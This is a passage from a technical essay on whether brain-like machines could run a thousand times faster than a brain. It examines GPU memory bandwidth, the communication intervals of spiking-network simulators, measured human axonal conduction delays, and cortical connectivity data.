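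### A thousand copies at human speed

Jacob Cannell, whose 2011 essay described an artificial cortex running a million times faster than a brain, later argued that GPUs would not allow such a speed-up. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell calculates that one GPU of the time did roughly as much arithmetic as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the strengths of a brain's connections. Holding one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which together would have a thousand times the brain's computing power. In the discussion of the 2022 essay, Cannell says these GPUs would run a thousand copies of the network, each at about human speed, rather than one copy a thousand times faster.

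A GPU stores connection strengths in memory chips beside the processor and has to transfer them to the processor each time it uses them. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2 terabytes a second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 40 ms. If connection strengths fill that memory and the network uses all of them at every step, it can run only about 25 steps a second, and most of the arithmetic units are idle. Running extra copies of the same network can use those idle units, because all the copies can use the same connection strengths after a single read.

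In a brain, each synapse stores its own connection strength, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. Cannell estimates that there are about 10,000 connection strengths for every output, so a GPU, which has to move the strengths, moves about 10,000 times as much data over a similar distance and uses correspondingly more energy.

Cannell doesn't expect smaller transistors to solve the problem. If engineers make every feature of a flat chip ten times smaller, a hundred times as many transistors fit on it, but only about ten times as many wires can leave it. Each generation of chips can therefore do more arithmetic for every number it can fetch from outside.

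For training, a thousand copies of a mind may be nearly as good as one copy running at 1,000× speed. Cannell estimates that either could get through a human lifetime of experience in about a month. For the thousand copies, this assumes that they can pool what they learn, and they don't help with a problem that needs one long chain of reasoning.

The limit on memory speed doesn't prevent the owner from using more GPUs to run one network faster, though Cannell says that a million GPUs would only give a million copies. If a million GPUs shared one network, each would hold a thousandth as much of it and could read its share in 40 µs instead of 40 ms. The network could then take 25,000 steps a second, a 250× speed-up over a brain that takes 100. Four million GPUs would cut the reading time to 10 µs, fast enough for 1,000×.

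The obstacle at that point is latency. At 1,000×, a step that lasts 10 ms in the brain has to fit into 10 µs. The smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes 4.5 µs, leaving 5.5 µs for millions of GPUs to exchange their results, even if each GPU reads its memory while it computes. If the simulation needs 1 ms steps, each step has to fit into 1 µs, which is less time than the multiplication alone takes. Cannell's conclusion that GPUs won't run a brain-sized network at 1,000× in the near future therefore looks sound for chips like these, but memory speed is only part of the reason.

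The calculation also assumes that the network uses every connection at every step. Few neurons in a brain fire within any 10 ms, so a program could in principle fetch only the connections of those that did. But the chip engineer in the discussion of Erdil's essay notes that GPUs gain little from skipping connections unless the skipped ones follow a regular pattern. The engineer expects chips with proper support for irregular patterns to run such networks perhaps 100 times faster.

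Cannell's doubts apply to GPUs and other machines that keep memory separate from processing. Cannell still thinks a 1,000× speed-up is probably possible on neuromorphic hardware, which can store each connection's strength where the arithmetic happens, though not until after GPUs have produced human-level AI. Such a machine would not have to move its connection strengths, but it would still have to deliver its spikes on time.

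## The view that slow nerve fibres leave room for slow links

Nerve signals take several milliseconds to cross the brain, so a neuron responds to what a distant region sent out earlier, not to what it is doing at that moment. On the third view, a machine that copies the brain can take advantage of this delay, because messages that represent slow spikes don't have to be fast.

### Cutting the brain into cubes

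One version of the argument comes from the debate about Karnofsky's essay, where it answered the toy model in which every node needs the whole brain's data. The reader who favoured a few fast minds pointed out that the brain's signals move at tens of metres per second and have to pass through the tissue between their source and destination. An engineer could therefore cut the brain into thousands of small cubes and give each one its own node. The only data a node would need from the rest of the brain would be the spikes entering through its cube's six faces. It would simulate everything inside the cube and pass on the spikes that leave.

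The computing for a cube grows with its volume, but the traffic grows only with its surface, because a limited number of fibres fit through each square millimetre of tissue. Suppose the machine has to run eight times faster and every node is already working at full capacity. The engineer needs eight times as many nodes, each with a cube of one-eighth the volume. Such a cube is half as wide and has a quarter of the surface, so a quarter as many spikes cross its faces per second of brain activity. But the machine now completes eight of those seconds every second, so each node's traffic doubles. In general:

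width of each cube ∝ 1 ÷ (speed-up)^(1/3)

traffic per node ∝ speed-up × width² = (speed-up)^(1/3)

In the toy model, traffic per node rises in direct proportion to the speed-up.

| Speed-up | Nodes | Width of each cube | Traffic per node in the toy model | Traffic per node with cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8× | 8 | 1/2 | 8 | 2 |
| 64× | 64 | 1/4 | 64 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 1,000 | 1/10 | 1,000 | 10 |

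If a node can carry 10 units of traffic, as in the toy model, cutting the brain into cubes raises the maximum speed-up from 10× to 1,000×. The gain is smaller for the cortex because it is a sheet only a few millimetres thick. Pieces wider than that are tiles, with neighbours only along their edges. Each tile's traffic grows with the square root of the speed-up, so the maximum is 100×.

The commenter who made the toy model accepted the cubes argument but still expected bandwidth to become the limit, because each node's traffic grows as the cubes shrink while its computing load stays the same. The formula supports this but doesn't give the speed at which bandwidth becomes the limit.

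Hardware trends also support the commenter's view. In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019) compare two Japanese supercomputers, K and Fugaku, released about ten years apart. They expected each Fugaku node to have about 20 times the computing power of a K node but only twice the network bandwidth. A tile with 20 times as many neurons has edges about 4.5 times as long, so its traffic would grow more than the bandwidth.

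Igarashi and colleagues also put a version of the cubes argument into practice. They divided a model of the cortical sheet into square tiles about 1.3 millimetres wide, one for each of 63,504 nodes of the K computer. No connection in the model spans more than 1.3 millimetres across the sheet, so each tile exchanges spikes only with the eight around it. Each node's traffic therefore stays the same as the sheet grows, and the run time hardly changed as the team added tiles. The largest model had 6 billion neurons and ran about 350 times slower than a brain.

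That model had no long-range connections, and *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* describes tiling as difficult to extend to models with many of them. Passing long-range spikes from cube to cube would waste most of their slack. A spike that travels 10 centimetres at 10 metres per second takes 10 ms and crosses a hundred 1-millimetre cubes, spending 0.1 ms in each. Even at human speed, every handover would have to finish within 0.1 ms, whereas a message sent straight to its destination would have the full 10 ms.

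### How long a node can run on its own

Many kinds of parallel simulation rely on a more general form of this argument. A processor can safely run on its own as long as no message from another processor could reach it. When several processors each simulate part of a computer network, for example, that interval is the shortest latency of any simulated link between parts on different processors. In a brain simulation, it is the minimum delay.

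*Exploiting network topology* traces the idea of using the brain's delays in this way to the simulators SPLIT (1998) and NEOSIM (2001). *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) credits Morrison and colleagues (2005) with the method that NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks, still follows. In this method, all nodes compute for one minimum delay, exchange the spikes from that period in a single batch, and then continue.

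Suppose two nodes, A and B, each simulate half of a network in steps of 0.1 ms, and the fastest neural connection between the halves takes 1 ms of simulated time. Both nodes compute the first ten steps without communicating. At 0.3 ms, a neuron on A fires. Its spike cannot affect any neuron on B before 1.3 ms, so B doesn't need the spike data yet. At 1.0 ms, the nodes stop and swap lists of the spikes from the past millisecond. B then schedules the spike to reach each target at the right time, which is 1.3 ms if the connection takes 1 ms, or 4.3 ms if it takes 4 ms. The result is the same as if the nodes had exchanged spikes after every step, but with a tenth as many exchanges.

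In this scheme, the processors are idle during each exchange. Igarashi and colleagues avoid much of the waiting by exchanging spikes twice per minimum delay. With a minimum delay of 1 ms, the spikes from the first half-millisecond travel while the nodes compute the second, and they arrive in time for the third. Latency then adds nothing to the run time, provided that the messages arrive before the nodes finish computing.

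This overlap only helps while computing takes longer than communication. Suppose computing 1 ms of brain activity takes 8 µs and a message takes 2 µs. Nodes that stop for each exchange need 10 µs, for a speed-up of 100×, while overlapping nodes need 8 µs, for 125×. If faster processors cut the computing time to 1 µs, the nodes that stop need 3 µs, for about 330×. The overlapping nodes need 4 µs, for 250×, because they wait for two messages in a row. Slow links therefore limit both methods at high speed-ups.

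### The fastest connection sets the interval

The minimum delay can be far shorter than the average. According to Pronold and colleagues, signals between neurons a few micrometres apart can arrive within a fraction of a millisecond. In the main test network of *Exploiting network topology*, the average delay is 1.25 ms within a brain area and 5 ms between areas, but the shortest is 0.1 ms.

NEST normally assigns neurons to the nodes in turn, so that each node has a similar amount of work. This puts close neighbours on different nodes, and all the nodes have to exchange spikes every 0.1 ms. Giving each node a cube of the brain instead reduces the traffic but not the frequency of exchanges, because every face between cubes separates some neurons that are only micrometres apart.

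Simulators also differ in which connections they count when setting the communication interval. NEST's documentation page *Scheduling and simulation flow* defines the minimum delay as the shortest in the whole network, even if that connection lies within one node. *Parallel network simulations with NEURON* (2006) describes a simulator that counts only connections between processors. Moving two tightly coupled neurons onto the same processor can therefore lengthen the interval in NEURON but not in NEST, which needed new code before it could benefit from better placement.

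Gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons, are a harder case. They occur in many parts of the mammalian brain, including the visual cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. The current through a gap junction depends on the voltage difference between the two cells at that instant. Simulations usually treat the effect as immediate, which leaves no time for a slow link to deliver the data. If the two cells are on different nodes, each node needs the other cell's voltage at all times.

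The simplest workaround is to exchange voltages at every time step and treat them as constant in between. *A unified framework for spiking and gap-junction interactions* (2015) shows that this causes errors. Two identical neurons joined by a gap junction should behave as if they were unconnected, because no current flows between them. With this method, their simulated voltages drifted noticeably from the correct values within one second of biological time.

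In the paper's alternative, each node estimates how the other cell's voltage will change over the next minimum delay. Both nodes compute the interval, swap voltage curves, and repeat the calculation with the improved curves until the results settle. This keeps the long interval but requires an extra exchange for every repetition. If the results took five rounds to settle, each round of messages would have at most a fifth of the original latency budget. The extra data also takes time. In a test with about 30 million neurons on a supercomputer, a simulation with even a single round took 2.5 times as long as one without gap junctions.

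### Keeping close neighbours on one node

Gap junctions join only cells that touch, and the spikes that arrive soonest travel only short distances. Placing neighbouring neurons on the same node can therefore keep most of these signals off the links between nodes. *Exploiting network topology* tests this by giving each brain area its own node. The fastest connection between nodes then takes 1 ms instead of 0.1 ms, so the nodes need to exchange data only a tenth as often.

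With 128 areas of 130,000 neurons each, this arrangement cut data transfer time by 76% and the time nodes spent waiting for one another by 48%. The whole simulation took about 30% less time. Most of the benefit came from lengthening the interval to 0.5 ms, and lengthening it beyond 1 ms added almost nothing.

The results were less consistent for a realistic model of the macaque visual cortex, whose areas differ in size and activity. The new arrangement was 42% faster than the old one on one supercomputer but about as fast on another, where the other nodes had to wait for those simulating busy areas. One area, V2, produced 68% more spikes than average, and its node took 24% longer than average to complete each cycle.

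The 1 ms interval was partly the researchers' own choice, because they ruled out shorter delays between areas. They noticed no effect on the network's activity when they did this. Designers of spiking hardware could probably gain some time for communication in the same way. But the lack of a noticeable effect in a network of simple model neurons is weak evidence that a person's behaviour would stay the same in an emulation.

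The macaque model also makes the areas easier to separate than they are in a real brain. It includes only one square millimetre of each area, so it has no borders between neighbouring areas. In a real cortex, neurons on either side of such a border can be micrometres apart. Real areas are also much larger. The human cortex covers about a quarter of a square metre, and if it has around a hundred areas, they average 2,500 square millimetres each. An area that size would need many nodes with fast connections between them.

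These simulations also ran far too slowly to test the links. With 128 nodes, computing 1 ms of brain activity took 13 ms on average, so even a link with a latency of 100 µs would have added less than 1%. Nodes spent most of their communication time waiting for the slowest node. Exchanging data less often shortens this wait because a node that is slow in one cycle may be fast in the next. If these variations were independent, exchanging a tenth as often would cut the waiting by 68%. The measured reduction was smaller because slow nodes often stayed slow for thousands of cycles.

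Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, found a way to exceed the minimum delay. Their nodes keep computing even when a spike might be on its way. If a spike arrives late, the node returns the affected neuron to its state before the spike was due and recalculates from there. If this changes the neuron's output, the node sends a correction. The method works because neurons fire rarely, so there is usually no late spike to correct for.

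Feng and colleagues got the best results when all nodes synchronised every 20 steps, or 2 ms. Longer intervals caused more recalculation without saving more time. On a model of a marmoset monkey's brain with 116 areas, their program ran up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, the simulator it builds on. On a model of a single densely connected patch of cortex, it ran at most 1.1 times as fast, and performance fell as they added nodes. Analogue hardware like BrainScaleS-2 could not use this method, because its circuits cannot return to an earlier state.

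### Fast links within regions, slower links between them

When a brain area is too large for one node, *Exploiting network topology* proposes a group of nodes that exchange spikes among themselves at short intervals. Groups would exchange spikes with each other only as often as the slower connections between areas require. The machine's physical layout can follow the same pattern. *CORTEX* (2024) assigns whole areas to sets of processes because connections are much denser within an area than between areas, and Feng and colleagues also place those processes close together in the machine.

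Links between regions can have higher latency, but they still need plenty of bandwidth. In the macaque model, about a third of all connections, or around 1,800 per neuron, run between areas. NEST reduces the traffic by sending a spike to each node only once, and the node then delivers it to all its targets there.

Longer delays can reduce the bandwidth a link needs. *ChroNoC* (2026) describes a neuromorphic design in which neurons take turns using the chip's network. If a neuron's spikes are delayed by five time steps, the chip can spread their transmission over as many as five rounds instead of reserving capacity in every round. The saving depends on the shortest delay among the neurons on each core, so here too it helps to choose carefully which neurons share a core.

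With minimum delays of 0.1 ms within a region and 1 ms between regions, links between regions can be ten times slower than local ones at any speed-up. The time allowed for both still shrinks as the machine speeds up. At 1,000×, a local exchange has to finish within 100 ns and an exchange between regions within 1 µs.

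## How fast and how widely the brain's own signals travel

Whether a fast brain-like machine can use slow links depends partly on how many of the brain's signals travel between regions and how long they take. The simulations in the previous section assumed values for both. In the main test network of *Exploiting network topology*, for example, the average delay between areas was 5 ms. Measurements in people, mostly epilepsy patients with electrodes in or on the brain, give a typical delay about twice as long.

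### Why thick, insulated fibres are faster

A spike travels along an axon because each stretch sets off the next. Charged atoms flow in through the membrane, and the current spreads along the inside of the fibre, raising the voltage further on until that stretch fires too. The current spreads further in a thicker fibre, so each stretch can set off one further away. This is because the resistance inside falls with the square of the diameter, while the area of membrane the current must charge grows only in proportion to the diameter.

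Many axons also have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator that other cells wrap around them. It keeps current from leaking out and reduces the charge that the membrane needs before it fires. The axon is bare only at short gaps in the sheath, so the spike in effect jumps from gap to gap. Thicker fibres have wider-spaced gaps, and the speed of a myelinated axon rises roughly in proportion to its diameter. Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives the formula

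speed (metres per second) = (5.5 ÷ g) × diameter (micrometres)

where g is the diameter of the axon alone divided by its diameter with the sheath included. Innocenti found that g was about 0.7 in both a mouse's brain and a monkey's spinal cord, so each micrometre of diameter adds nearly 8 metres per second. Axons without myelin are far slower. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, put them below 1 metre per second, and cite speeds of 0.2 to 0.4 for the slowest connections within one hemisphere of a rabbit's cortex.

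Bostrom and Hanson both use 120 metres per second as the top speed of a nerve signal. That is the speed of the largest fibres outside the brain, such as those that run to the muscles. By Innocenti's formula, an axon would need to be about 15 micrometres wide to reach it. Liewald and colleagues used an electron microscope to measure myelinated axons in white matter, the mass of fibres beneath the cortex, from three human brains. Most were less than 1 micrometre wide, with medians of around 0.5 micrometres. The thickest fibre they found in a deliberate search was 9 micrometres wide. Such a fibre might conduct at about 70 metres per second by the formula, or 45 by the cat measurements that Liewald and colleagues cite.

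The fastest cortical axons anyone had recorded in monkeys carried signals at 27 metres per second. A signal would need to travel at about 30 metres per second to cross 15 centimetres of human brain in 5 ms, and Liewald and colleagues think the brain's few thickest fibres may carry signals that fast. Using 30 metres per second instead of 120 makes the optimists' comparison more favourable to electronics, because it raises Hanson's lower ratio of signal speed on circuit boards to signal speed in nerves from about one million to five million. It also shrinks the largest brain that meets Bostrom's 10 ms condition from 60 centimetres across to 15, about the length of an actual human brain.

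Faster axons take up more space in the brain. An axon that conducts twice as fast has to be twice as wide, which gives it four times the cross-section. Figures in Rosen and Halgren (2022), *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, imply that a person has about 0.45 litres of white matter. If every fibre doubled its speed, the white matter would swell to 1.8 litres, more than the volume of a whole brain, and the fibres would have to grow longer to get around it. Even with mostly thin fibres, white matter makes up over 40% of the human neocortex, compared with 6% in a hedgehog. Thick fibres also use more energy, because more charged atoms enter with each spike and the cell has to pump them out again. Large brains save space and energy by adding only a small number of very thick axons and leaving the rest about as thin as those of small animals.

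### Delays measured in people

Before operating on a patient with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes insert electrodes deep into the brain and pass brief pulses of current between two neighbouring contacts, usually one per second. Each pulse triggers spikes that travel along axons to other parts of the brain, where other contacts record a voltage wave. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, analysed 774,445 of these responses from 780 patients.

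The time of the wave's peak is a poor measure of travel time because it also includes the time the receiving neurons take to respond. Lemaréchal and colleagues therefore fitted each response with a mathematical model of two connected groups of neurons to estimate the conduction delay separately from the speed of the receiving synapses. They discarded the 22% of responses that the model fitted badly.

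In patients over 15, the median conduction delay between connected regions was 10.2 ms, and only 16% of delays exceeded 20 ms. The median speed was 3.9 metres per second, over paths with a median length of 43 millimetres. The response peaked much later, at a median of 37 ms after the pulse. Conduction accounts for little more than a quarter of that time, and the neurons' own response takes up most of the rest. At 1,000×, the latency budget for the median connection is about 10 µs, roughly ten times the latency Ilmberger and Schemmel measured between chips.

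Anatomical estimates agree with this speed. Innocenti's formula predicts that an axon 0.5 micrometres wide conducts at 3.9 metres per second, the same as the median from the patients. Neither method is precise enough to expect so close a match, but the agreement makes a large error in both unlikely. The typical delay may be longer than 10 ms, since Liewald and colleagues warn that electrical recordings tend to pick up the faster fibres. The method used on the patients also worked for only 8% of the possible connections between hemispheres, so most of the measured delays come from within one hemisphere.

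van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, applied single pulses to 74 patients aged 4 to 51, using electrodes on the brain's surface. Along the long tracts that join the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, speed roughly doubled from 1.5 to 3 metres per second in childhood to between 3 and 6 in adults, and delays went on falling until at least the age of 30. Short fibres that loop between neighbouring folds of the cortex reached only 2 to 3 metres per second. All these speeds come from the peak of the response, so the true conduction speeds must be higher. The same method gave Lemaréchal and colleagues a median of just 1.1 metres per second, probably because they included many short connections, where the response time of the neurons makes up more of the total.

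Electrical pulses are less useful for measuring delays between the hemispheres, where the best estimates come from anatomy. Most signals between the hemispheres pass through the corpus callosum, a thick band of fibres. Caminiti, Carducci and colleagues (2013), in *Diameter, length, speed, and conduction delay of callosal axons*, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the length of these fibres in 13 volunteers, then calculated delays from those lengths and axon diameters from tissue samples. They had first checked in monkeys that lengths from MRI gave nearly the same delays as lengths measured in tissue. The areas for movement and touch had the shortest delays, and the temporal, parietal and visual areas had the longest. Innocenti, who worked on that study, gives computed delays of 10 ms for connections between prefrontal and motor areas and 12 to 13 ms for parietal ones. Ringo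 and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, calculated a one-way delay of more than 25 ms for an average-sized fibre between the temporal lobes.

| Connection | Conduction delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Within one region of cortex | under 1 ms | Lemaréchal and colleagues |
| Between neighbouring regions | up to 5 ms | Lemaréchal and colleagues |
| Median for connected regions | 10.2 ms | Lemaréchal and colleagues |
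| Between hemispheres, parietal areas | 12 to 13 ms | Innocenti |
| Frontal to parietal area, same hemisphere (one example) | 17 ms | Lemaréchal and colleagues |
| Between hemispheres, temporal lobes, average fibre | over 25 ms | Ringo and colleagues |
| Between hemispheres, two frontal areas (one example) | 26 ms | Lemaréchal and colleagues |

The first row is the least certain. The stimulating pulse obscures the recording for several milliseconds, and Lemaréchal and colleagues replaced the first 6 ms after it with a smooth curve, so their shortest delay estimates depend heavily on the model. Other evidence suggests that many local connections are slower. Most axons within the cortex are thin and have no myelin, and *Macroscale traveling waves evoked by single-pulse stimulation of the human brain* gives speeds of 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second for waves of activity spreading through a patch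 of tissue. At 0.3 metres per second, a spike takes more than 3 ms to travel 1 millimetre, a time in which a spike in a myelinated fibre of average speed travels 13 millimetres. A recent model of the marmoset cortex, *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, assumes a delay of 2 ms for every local connection and a speed of 3.5 metres per second between areas.

Synaptic delay adds to all these figures. At an ordinary chemical synapse it is at least a few tenths of a millisecond and often a millisecond or more. This adds little to the total delay between hemispheres, but it may be most of the delay between neighbouring neurons. The shortest delay in many simulations is 0.1 ms. In that time, a spike moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 30 micrometres, and it must still cross the synapse. Total delays this short should therefore be rare in a real cortex, except at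 gap junctions.

Once the signal has crossed, the receiving neurons respond gradually. Lemaréchal and colleagues estimated how quickly this response builds up and fades, and found median time constants of 5.8 ms for synapses that excite the next cell and 7.3 ms for those that inhibit it. The shortest were in regions for sensation and movement. In a machine, the processor computes this response, so a slow link doesn't make it harder to reproduce.

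### How much of the traffic is local

The best data on where a patch of cortex gets its input come from macaque monkeys. Researchers inject a dye that axon endings absorb and carry back to their cell bodies, then count the dyed cells in the rest of the brain. *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks* reports the results for eight areas. About 80% of the neurons that sent input to the injected spot were in the same area, 15% were in neighbouring areas, 3% were in more distant parts of the cortex, and 1.3% were in deeper structures.

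*Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) extended the work to 29 of the macaque's 91 areas. More than 70% of the input to any point came from within 1.5 to 2.5 millimetres. Beyond that, the number of projecting neurons fell exponentially with distance at a rate of 0.188 per millimetre, halving every 3.7 millimetres. At 20 millimetres it was down to about a fortieth, and at 50 to less than a ten-thousandth.

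These proportions favour the grouped layout that *Exploiting network topology* proposes. The human cortex has about 92,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface, according to Rosen and Halgren, so a circle with a radius of 2 millimetres holds around 1.2 million. If human wiring resembles the macaque's, a neuron at the centre gets roughly 70% of its cortical input from within the circle. But neurons near the edge get much of theirs from the next patch, so the groups would still need quick links to their neighbours. The macaque cortex simulated in *Exploiting network topology* was a harder test of this layout, because a third of its connections ran between areas, a larger share than the dye counts suggest.

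Rosen and Halgren estimated the number of long-range axons in the human cortex. MRI can trace the paths of fibre bundles and show which are larger, but it doesn't count the axons in them. Rosen and Halgren therefore calibrated the MRI traces using the corpus callosum, where anatomists have counted fibres under the microscope. Multiplying the density of 370,000 axons per square millimetre by the callosum's average cross-section of 689 square millimetres gives about 260 million axons. They compared this total with the MRI traces through the callosum in 1,065 people, calculated that each trace represented two axons, and applied the same ratio to the rest of the cortex.

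An estimated 2.43 billion axons connect the 360 areas of the cortex. Half of these lead only to a neighbouring area. The cortex has about 11.5 billion pyramidal cells, the neurons that send out its long axons, so fewer than 11% of them project beyond a neighbouring area. The median pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 axons, and the median pair in opposite hemispheres about 1,300. Only about 58,000 axons connect the core parts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for producing and understanding speech.

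Rosen and Halgren expect the count for any one pair of areas to be right only to within a factor of ten. The total is harder to dispute, because the axons they counted would already fill 96% of the white matter, leaving little space for more. When they repeated the calculation with another team's MRI traces, the total was 840 million, about a third of their first figure. In the commentary *The highways and byways of the brain*, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) call the number of fibres between most areas "astoundingly small".

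If each of the 2.43 billion axons carries one spike a second, which is within the range AI Impacts gives, and each spike takes the 128 bits that Kauth and colleagues allow, a machine's traffic between regions would total roughly 310 gigabits a second. Cannell estimated 100 gigabits a second in 2011. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, each of the 360 areas would send an average of about 860 gigabits a second, which one or two of today's fastest network links could carry. This estimate assumes that the machine sends each spike once per axon and copies it to the axon's synapses on arrival. It leaves out the spare capacity that Moradi and Manohar recommend for keeping spikes on time.

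Larger brains also have fewer direct connections for their size. *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex* reports that axons from one injected spot reach at most about 10 millimetres in a mouse, far enough to connect any two parts of the cortex. In a macaque they reach at most about 50 millimetres, only half the length of the cortex. In people, two randomly chosen neurons have about a one in a million chance of being directly connected, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

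Yet long-range connections are widespread, even though they are few. Of the possible links between the 29 areas that Markov and colleagues studied, 66% existed, though many consisted of only a handful of axons. This supports the doubters' claim that any two parts of the brain are only a few steps apart. Most of the weak links added little capacity. When Markov and colleagues deleted links from a computer model of the network, starting with the weakest, their measure of how well information could flow through the whole network did not change until 76% of the links were gone.

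A small share of a neuron's input can still have a large effect. Rosen and Halgren point out that in the layer of the monkey primary visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive, the axons carrying those signals form only about 5% of the synapses but have a disproportionately large effect on when the neurons fire. A designer therefore can't assume that late or lost messages between regions are harmless just because they are few.

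### How much the timing matters

Some features of the brain suggest that signals between regions have to arrive at particular times. Basu, Appukuttan and colleagues (2022), in *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, examined the axons that connect the two hemispheres in mice. The myelinated axons that excite neurons in the other hemisphere were wider than those that inhibit them, but the inhibitory ones had thicker myelin. In a computer model with these dimensions, spikes in both kinds of axon reached the other side almost simultaneously. In people, Lemaréchal and colleagues found that signals between the right insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, and nearly all of the same hemisphere took less than 6 to 8 ms regardless of distance. The delays would vary more if they depended only on the length of the connection.

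Brain rhythms are cycles in which large groups of neurons become more and less active together, lasting from about a hundredth of a second to several seconds. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer pointed out in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (2013) that mammals share the same rhythms at similar frequencies, although their brains differ in volume by a factor of many thousands. Some signals have to travel faster in a larger brain to keep distant regions in step. Liewald and colleagues consider this a likely reason that large brains have a few very thick axons. They also cite experiments in mice and cats in which cutting the corpus callosum abolished synchrony between the hemispheres.

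Comparisons between species support the idea, at least for the fastest signals. In mice, activity takes about 10 ms to pass from the cortical area for touch to the one for movement, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. At the estimated speed of 0.14 metres per second, it travels 1.4 millimetres. The median human connection covers thirty times that distance in the same time, although the mouse figure includes delays at synapses. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports that signals between hemispheres also take a similar time in rats, monkeys and people.

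Delays along ordinary fibres have grown during evolution. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) estimates that callosal delays are twice as long in people as in macaques and that their range is about three times as wide. A minority of axons therefore seems to maintain timing over long distances. Rhythms may also keep their frequency in larger brains partly because local circuits set it, in which case they are weaker evidence about long-range delays.

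Diseases that strip myelin from axons slow the brain's signals. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* found longer delays in patients than in healthy people, especially along damaged tracts. Many people with multiple sclerosis also think more slowly, but the disease blocks some signals altogether and destroys axons, so delay alone can't account for the slower thinking. Normal development is in some ways a better test. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that signals in children's long tracts travel at about half the adult speed, and children's brains work well with these delays. However, a child's brain has always had them and can adapt as they shorten, whereas in an emulation of an adult brain the delays would change all at once.

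Ringo and colleagues suggest that the brain's hemispheres specialise because the connections between them are slow. One crossing of the corpus callosum may take a tolerable time, but a calculation that needed many crossings would be far too slow, so the brain would do better to gather everything needed for a detailed, urgent task into one hemisphere. Their idea predicts that animals with very large brains, such as elephants and whales, should also have strongly specialised hemispheres. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* reports that a large comparison across mammals gave only partial support to the link between delays and specialisation.

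Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some patients to stop seizures from spreading, which almost completely disconnects the two hemispheres. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested such patients from the 1960s onwards. In everyday life most of them talked, walked and reasoned much as before, but they failed at tasks that required one hemisphere to use information available only to the other. A patient who saw an object only on the left usually couldn't name it, because the image went to the right hemisphere and speech depended on the left. The corpus callosum's axons, about 260 million of them, can therefore be cut without destroying intelligence. But each hemisphere keeps its own long-range connections, so these patients reveal little about how a mind would cope if those were cut or slowed.

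A simpler experiment measures how much time crossing the callosum adds to a reaction. Albert Poffenberger devised the task in the early twentieth century. A person presses a button on seeing a flash. If the flash is on the same side as the responding hand, one hemisphere can both process the flash and control the hand. If it is on the opposite side, the signal has to cross, and the response comes 3 to 5 ms later. Innocenti notes that this is much less than the 10 ms or more that a typical callosal fibre needs. One explanation is that the signal crosses on many fibres at once and the fastest trigger the response. The extra delay is much greater in people whose callosum is missing or cut, but they can still do the task.

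If only the fastest fibres matter for a quick response, a machine's designer should base the latency budget on them, not on the median. For Poffenberger's task, the budget would be 3 to 5 ms instead of 10 ms, which is still 3 to 5 µs at 1,000× speed. An emulation would also have to hold back the messages for slower fibres until they were due. Liewald and colleagues point out that a neuron whose inputs have a wide range of delays can recognise longer patterns in time, because signals sent at different times arrive together. Delivering every spike as early as possible would destroy those patterns.

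### How many steps a quick perception takes

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued from the slowness of neurons that the brain must work in parallel, a conclusion Bostrom also reached later. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a face or understand a word within a few hundred milliseconds, so the whole process must fit into about a hundred sequential steps. No programmer of the time could write a conventional program that recognised a face in a hundred instructions.

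*Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), by Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot, suggests a smaller number for simple perceptions. Volunteers saw photographs for 20 ms each and had to decide whether they contained an animal. They were right about 94% of the time, and scalp electrodes recorded different activity for pictures with and without animals from about 150 ms after the picture appeared. Thorpe had earlier estimated that signals pass through about ten stages between the eye and the areas that recognise objects. Each stage then has little more than 10 ms, in which most neurons can fire only once or not at all. Distant regions hardly have time to send signals back and forth before the brain has told the two sorts of picture apart.

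With so few steps, the links add little total delay. Suppose a machine puts each of the ten stages on a different chip, and a signal takes 1 µs to pass between chips, as on BrainScaleS-2. The links then take 10 µs in total for a perception that takes a brain 150 ms, so the speed-up could be at most 15,000×, even if computing took no time. Feldman and Ballard's hundred steps in half a second, with a link at every step, would limit it to 5,000×. The chip engineer's 187 layers, each with the same 1 µs link, limited it to only 1,600×.

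Slower kinds of thought probably need more exchanges between brain regions, but nerve conduction limits how many can happen each second. At the median delay of 10.2 ms each way, two regions could complete at most 49 round trips a second. If each region waited for the other's response to peak, at 37 ms, they could complete only about 13.

These counts apply to a machine whose designers can choose when its parts communicate. An emulation divided among many nodes has to exchange spikes once per minimum delay, however few steps the task requires. If that delay is 1 ms, the emulation makes 150 exchanges in the time the brain takes to identify the animal, instead of about ten.

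## How fast simulated cortex has been made to run

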